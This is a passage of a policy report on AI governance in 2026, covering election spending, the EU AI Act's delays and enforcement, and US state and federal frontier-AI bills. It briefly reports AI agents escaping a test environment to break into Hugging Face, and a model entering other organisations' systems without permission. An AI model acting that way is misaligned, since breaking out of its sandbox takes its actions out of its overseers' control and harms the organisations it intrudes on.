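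He has a point about permission, since no law forces a laboratory to release its next model on schedule. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, which is roughly what Sacks's theory predicts. But the theory works best for harms that customers notice and courts can trace to a company. Liability also can't deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for, and it doesn't get Benton's colleagues out of their trap.

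Other critics focused on who would gain. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. From a very different perspective, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting one of the competitors set the pace. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares while talking of a $30 trillion market.

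A limit that slows every company equally favours whoever is in front. Amodei comes close to conceding this when he says that coordination would let the leading developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Musk and Altman both compete with Anthropic, so their endorsements are evidence against the claim that the plan helps only Anthropic, although Musk also sells it a good deal of data centre capacity. The endorsements are weaker evidence against the broader charge that established companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers and open models. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, and the critics' case is strongest as an argument for giving the decisions to someone other than the companies.

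On Sunday, Trump rejected a call for a slowdown that the heads of three leading AI companies had made about a day earlier. He said the government could put up guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. His main argument was that "whoever wins with AI wins".

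### What the campaign money bought

The camps also fought each other in elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that the super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Bores was their main target. By Sataua's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores a little lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

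Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Stan noted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore probably didn't gain much of an ally, but its spending may still have worked if it makes legislators elsewhere more hesitant to write a law like the RAISE Act.

AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by the end of the campaign. The often-quoted figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The table lists some of the races in which AI money went toward supporting or opposing a candidate, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

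| Race | Spending by light-regulation groups | Spending by stronger-safeguards groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
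| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The groups that wanted light regulation got the result they wanted in two of their five races here, and the groups that wanted stronger safeguards did in three of their six. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republicans it backed in Florida and Alabama lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. Because the election favoured one party so strongly, the results are weak evidence of how voters would choose between the two AI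 camps.

The election results showed how toxic AI money had become. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The AI-funded networks seem to have noticed this hostility beforehand, since only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by Sledge's count in late October. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, and it spent its general election money mostly on safe seats. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

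Much of the anger at data centres concerns electricity bills, water and farmland, so it shouldn't be taken as support for the safety-first camp. Someone who wants the local data centre cancelled may have no opinion about rogue agents. In the June essay, Amodei calls the hostility largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety.

### Is the gap widening?

The public is much less divided than the campaigns. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly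 fewer about competing with China, Trump's main reason for going fast. Concern about speed crosses party lines, and few people think either party handles AI better.

These poll answers can't show how strongly people feel when they have to give something up. Respondents also rated economic growth as highly important, and someone who wants AI to slow down can still resent losing a tool they use every day. A single poll also can't establish a trend.

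Experts were more evenly split when researchers last surveyed them on a large scale. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and about a third preferred slower progress over the next five years, while slightly more preferred faster progress. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that similar shares of AI experts (56%) and the public (58%) worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face incident, so they can't show whether researchers in general have changed their views as their bosses have.

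The heads of the laboratories have moved toward the safety-first camp. In 2023 Musk signed the pause letter and Amodei saw no use for a pause. By September 2026 both wanted slower progress, as did Altman and leaders at Google. The innovation-first camp thus lost one of its better arguments, that the people who understand the technology best were not asking anyone to slow it down. Investors and the White House lead what remains of the camp, and they now have to argue against most of the industry whose freedom they defend.

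The two camps have moved further apart on the pace of AI. The laboratories used to disagree with the White House mainly about disclosure rules, but they now disagree about whether the technology should advance as fast as it can. Anthropic has demanded more with each of its moves, while Leading the Future's goals have not changed since it began.

On other questions the distance has shrunk. Leading the Future accepts some regulation, since it asks for a national standard. Amodei welcomed an executive order from Trump as a small step towards a greater role for government, and a later White House accord recommended outside evaluators much like the ones he had proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation but still called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The proposals being seriously considered in 2026 fall between the positions of the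 letter and the manifesto of 2023, and most of the movement has been towards the safety-first side.

The split slows governance at the stage where rules become law. In September, Garekar judged that Congress was divided and inactive, and that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. Nearly two-thirds of the public thought AI was moving too fast, but public concern doesn't speed up legislation when the president and the best-funded campaign group oppose the bill the laboratories are asking for.

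## The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union, unlike Congress, has passed a broad law on AI. The technology changed while legislators were writing the law, and they amended it days before its general start date. Most of the dates below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
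| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes general-purpose models |
| 13 June 2024 | Date of the final Act, which enters into force on 1 August |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices apply |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose models comes out |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
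| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The governance lag for general-purpose models was about 44 months, counting from ChatGPT's release to the day the Commission could enforce rules on them. Legislators finished the Act about 18.5 months after that release. Developers' first duties under it began 13.5 months later, and the Commission could punish breaches 12 months after that. More than half of the lag came after the text was final. The starting point is debatable, since OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, in 2020. Counting from then gives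 a lag of more than six years.

### Adding ChatGPT to a half-finished law

EU laws normally start with a proposal from the Commission. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act this process took a little over three years, and ChatGPT came out halfway through.

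Parekh cites *New York Times* reporting that the Commission had designed its draft for uses such as facial recognition. Because the draft was built around specific purposes, it did not provide for a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer program. The final Act therefore regulates such models separately. All developers of these models must document how a model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control.

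Nobody can say how much sooner the Act would have passed without this addition. But if the EU had finished the Act in 2022, it would have had to start again almost immediately.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The high-risk part of the Act, which dates from the original proposal, has taken much longer to arrive. It covers a list of sensitive uses, such as law enforcement and hiring, and AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers have to manage risks, use data of adequate quality and check that their system complies before they sell it. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, Parliament and Council said they had postponed these duties because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late.

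Standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, for example, but the Act gives no number. European standardisation bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, each provider must decide what the law requires and defend its interpretation to a regulator. Parliament and the Council acknowledged that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

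The Commission's guidance was late too. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still drafts in late July 2026, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Separate transparency duties require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and companies to label deepfakes. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still listed the guidelines on these duties as drafts three days before the duties began. Under the new timetable, the Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which would leave companies three months to use it.

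Member states had been slow to set up the authorities that supervise most AI systems. Some products also need a check by an approved outside body before sale, and the EU had too little capacity for these checks. The amendments therefore let bodies that already check regulated products assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months.

The Commission first wanted to tie the new start date to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027 as in 2026.

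Some high-risk systems won't have to comply even after the new dates. Those already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, more than nine years after the Commission proposed the Act.

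At METR's newer doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of AI agents would grow about thirteenfold during the 16-month postponement for listed uses. That figure probably overstates what the EU has lost, because these rules mostly concern how employers, police forces and other organisations use AI, and such uses spread more slowly than capabilities grow. The delay still matters for people harmed in the meantime, such as a job applicant whom a faulty hiring system rejects in 2027.

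The amendments passed quickly. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed them in November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text in June, the Council followed two weeks later, and the changes took effect eight months after the proposal, six days before the old deadline. The original Act had taken the same three institutions 38 months. This is good evidence against the idea that rulemaking takes a fixed number of years. However, postponing duties is easier than creating them, and the approaching deadline left little room for delay.

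The amendments also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, barely a year after the Commission's proposal. "Nudification" apps existed before the proposal, so the law lagged the technology by longer than that. The negotiations were short, probably partly because few politicians want to defend such apps.

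### The AI Office and its scientific panel

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. At the end of July 2026, a Commission official said the Office had 145 staff in six teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Other counts of the safety staff are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit, and the *New York Times* gives about 40.

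Whether 38 people are enough depends on how many companies they try to monitor. In August, the Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 providers, roughly one for each member of the safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

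The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office more work, including supervision of many AI systems that developers build on their own models. Parliament and Council wrote that the Office should have adequate resources for this, but they left the amount to the normal budget process. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, and whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

The Office also depends on outside experts, who were appointed late. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to use formal alerts from a panel of independent scientists to help cover that year. It had opened the call for members only on 16 June 2025, and applications closed in September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's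 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so the panel had no members for ten of the twelve months it was supposed to cover.

The scientific panel now has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve two-year terms. They warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test models. Their chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, complained in September about the lack of adults in the room. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control and about AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. By then, the panel could react to an incident within months.

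### Two explanations for the delays

Critics of the Act think the EU regulated too early and too rigidly. The *New York Times* now calls the law a cautionary tale, and the record gives this view some support. Legislators wrote detailed duties before anyone knew how to turn them into standards, then needed a second full legislative procedure to change the dates when they would apply. They also weakened some duties, so that companies no longer have to ensure their staff understand AI well enough and need only take measures to support this. They moved machinery from the Act's main regime to its own sector's rules. President Emmanuel Macron of France raised a larger concern in 2025, saying that Europe could have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate if the United States and China keep all the leading AI companies.

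The other explanation is that the law was workable, but companies fought it and the EU didn't build the capacity to apply it. The evidence on capacity is strong, because much of it comes from the EU's own account of the missing standards and authorities. The evidence on lobbying is thinner. Emborg wrote in the Verfassungsblog essay that AI companies lobbied to keep the models behind systems like ChatGPT out of the Act, and encouraged the idea that slowing the technology was impossible. But the Act covered those models anyway, and the essay doesn't show that lobbying caused the later delays.

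The two explanations overlap. Standards may be late both because of limited capacity and because the law required something engineers couldn't yet specify. A standard for the accuracy of a hiring system, for example, requires agreement on what an accurate hiring decision is, and a larger staff would not necessarily produce that agreement.

Neither explanation fits the rules on general-purpose models very well. Legislators added those rules late, under pressure, for a technology they barely knew, yet they took effect on schedule. The high-risk rules, under discussion since 2021, did not take effect on schedule, most likely because they require more people to act. A single office enforces the general-purpose rules against a few dozen companies, while the high-risk rules depend on standardisation bodies, 27 national governments and a very large number of businesses.

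The newer rules also didn't have to wait for formal standards, because the Commission used a code of practice instead. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act*, the code came out on 10 July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force. That was about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

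The code is soft law attached to binding duties. A company can use it to show that it complies or meet the duties another way, but refusing to sign doesn't exempt it from them. Signing gives a company less protection than following a formal standard would, because it creates no legal presumption of compliance. The EU gave up some legal certainty for speed, which seems to have been a good choice for models that change every few months. The same approach might suit high-risk systems less well, because a small firm selling one medical device has more use for a clear presumption of compliance than for flexible discussions with EU regulators.

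### What the Commission can enforce now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

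The amendments give the AI Office further powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. Officials can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can make a company's promises legally binding and charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it disobeys certain orders. Exceptions include most AI in regulated products and systems for critical infrastructure. Entering premises in the EU also won't help officials much with a test that runs in an American data centre.

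Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so the Act requires much less than the aircraft-style certification that Amodei proposed in June. The Commission can order changes to a model or remove it from the market, but only after it finds a problem.

Political pressure may also affect how far the Commission uses its powers. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. But a group of researchers and civil society organisations, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly. Touzet expected the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years.

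The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. The Office had been very cooperative over the previous year, but he thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

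### The exemption for research and testing

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which gave the Commission a case that tested the limits of the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains how two more definitions widen this exclusion. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. On that reading, the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only when the developer offers it in the EU, so a model that attacked a European hospital during testing could fall outside all of them.

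The exemption makes sense in product law, because an unsold toaster rarely hurts anyone outside the factory and heavy duties on testing may lead developers to do less of it. But an AI agent can reach outsiders through a network connection long before anyone buys it. Internal deployment raises the same concern, since a company can use a model for months before offering it to anyone else.

Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends. Some think it exempts all testing from the Act, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel, takes a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), where he argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Whether the exemption applies could depend largely on which model was running. A company testing a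 model it already sells in Europe can't easily claim that the model has yet to reach the market, but a company testing its next model can. The exemption would then protect developers most when they work with their newest models, whose behaviour they understand least.

The Commission has acted as if the Act applies. In its requests for information, it asked companies about external evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The AI Office had already read the documents the two companies volunteered and found them inadequate.

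On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases under the Act, against the same two companies, and could open them in December or wait until January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Officials can ask questions without deciding what the exemption covers, but they probably can't fine anyone without taking a position on it. OpenAI or Anthropic could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which might take years to decide whether the 2024 law covers a 2026 accident.

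## The United States: Congress, the states and the White House

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law like the EU's AI Act, and the country's binding rules for frontier models come from California, New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in all three states that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's took less than nine months from introduction to signature.

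Congress has ideas for legislation, and some federal bills borrow heavily from the state laws. The main difference is that more people can stop a bill in Congress. In all three states Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, so a bill needed only ordinary majorities and the governor's signature. A federal bill usually needs votes from both parties in the Senate. In 2026 it also needed the cooperation of a House speaker and a president who saw no reason to legislate.

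### California's second attempt

Even at the state level, one person can delay a law by a year. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

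California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

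Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, that January and expanded it in July along the lines of the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Most of SB 53 applies to developers that train models above the same computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but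 it doesn't let the state block a model.

California's governance lag was about 37 months, seven months shorter than the EU's, with both counted from ChatGPT's release. But California required less of companies, which can write down their existing safety procedures much faster than they can show a regulator that those procedures are good enough. Much also depends on how officials apply the law. Ziosi (2026) argues in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

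### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law than SB 53. Alex Bores, the assembly member whom Leading the Future later spent millions to defeat, introduced it in March 2025, and the legislature passed it about three months later, in June. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to drop this ban and bring the rest close to SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature passed it.

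Illinois went further than either when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Bill | Proposed | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | – | Safety plans, shutdown ability, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours |
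| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Before legislators by early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 |

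States could move quickly partly because they copied each other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities with international approaches. Illinois legislators didn't have to define a frontier developer themselves, because California had already done so.

By the end of November 2026, another expert report commissioned by Newsom had proposed much of what he had once vetoed. State-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest laboratories, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). Laboratories would have to report safety incidents and prove that they could shut down their models, and the state could order them to shut down a dangerous one.

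Newsom may have been right to wait, because in 2024 nobody had much experience of auditing frontier models and a disclosure law gave the state time to learn. Amodei's account of Anthropic's change of mind supports this view. But California may also have had most of the right ideas in 2024 and given up at least two years of practice in applying them. Both could be true, since SB 1047 might well have produced useful experience along with a good deal of wasted paperwork.

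California legislators introduced new AI bills on the first day of their session in December. One would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Others deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and with data about workers and consumers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode AI Action, thinks California could act within months. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bills that pass.

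### Where a federal bill can stop

Members of Congress can write a bill about as fast as state legislators can. Parekh writes that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted their AI bill in April 2026, when Anthropic was warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. On 4 June they and four colleagues published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as focused mainly on model safety and effects on workers.

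Under the draft, developers would publish safety reports before releasing frontier models and report accidents to a centre in the Commerce Department. Outside organisations licensed by the centre would audit the developers, and each violation could cost $1 million. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry feared the audits would expose trade secrets.

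By July, Trahan and Obernolte had turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, lists the changes. Developers would now have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and the public could see a federal register of large frontier developers. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the firms that check AI companies had stayed independent of them. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident don't require anyone to have been harmed. The bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in its definition of catastrophic risk, the same number as SB 53.

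The bill then stalled. House bills normally go first to a committee, whose chair decides whether members debate and vote on them. The chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by Parekh.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, filed a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require a "kill switch" for powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. By Parekh's account, Lieu couldn't get enough interest in it either.

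After a bill leaves committee, the majority's leaders decide whether it gets time on the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Neither party had united behind a plan by mid-September. Republican senators told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, three days after Amodei's call for a slowdown.

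In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so the majority party almost always needs help from the minority. Semafor thought that only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Its unusually influential sponsors, Republican majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

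Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said he still had no agreement with Democrats and that the committee could take up a bill only after the election, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A majority leader and a committee chair can remove most procedural obstacles in the Senate, so the problem was the lack of a deal. Cruz wants a federal law to deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

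The same morning, 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which skips committees, debate and a recorded vote as long as nobody objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

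Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with state laws and warned against legislating hastily.

Cruz alone therefore blocked the shortcut, but the bill was not about to become law. It didn't yet have a number, and any of the other 99 senators could have done the same. His complaint about haste has some merit for a bill that would create a new regulator. It is a weaker defence of the slow route, since he controlled the committee where a slower review would have taken place.

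In July, Warner had proposed weaker legislation that included a mandatory secure testing environment but kept incident reporting voluntary (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the proposal would have let the government test models, but not require developers to get its approval before release or fix the problems it found. Within ten weeks, Warner was asking for enforceable standards and mandatory incident reporting, but there was still no federal AI safety law.

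If a bill passed both chambers, the president could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. In September, Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

### After the midterms

On 19 November three House members released an outline of a bipartisan AI safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Kornbluh, government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. Companies would have to report incidents and would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. Because the plan covers internal use, it would apply to a model before its developer put it on the market, which the EU's AI Act, on one reading, does not.

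Kornbluh describes several other proposals from the same weeks. Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban recursive self-improvement. Adam Hamilton, a senator-elect from Kansas, wants an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

These proposals show a change in what politicians are willing to ask for, but most are a long way from becoming law. The Jacobs plan is an outline, and Kelly's is a framework. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that none of three Senate bills, including one from Sanders to ban superintelligence, had a timetable for a vote. Newsweek reports that federal lawmakers were considering in December what to do in the next Congress.

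The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so Trahan, Lieu and Warner would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will control both chambers, so they will choose the committee chairs, and Johnson will lose his power over the House agenda. But probably the two hardest obstacles will remain, because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump will still have his veto.

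### What the president can do alone

A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but the order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. Overriding state laws, known as preemption, normally requires an act of Congress.

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. In December, after another attempt in Congress failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) then asked Congress for a national law that would override burdensome state rules. Congress has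 not enacted such a law.

The White House moved faster on testing. At the start of June 2026, about two months after the warning about Mythos, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, developers of certain frontier models can choose whether to give the government access for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release.

Within about two months, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, complained that nobody could predict how the administration would treat a new model. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard and its standards for judging security risks opaque. The senators are Trump's political opponents, but companies have reason to share their complaint, because a secret standard can change as quickly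 as the technology does and gives developers little to plan around.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued one that required developers to report safety tests on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Collingridge preferred reversible decisions, but executive orders are too easily reversed, since companies have little reason to build anything lasting around a rule that disappears with each change of president.

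### The September accord

A few hours after Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump announced an agreement with industry leaders. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

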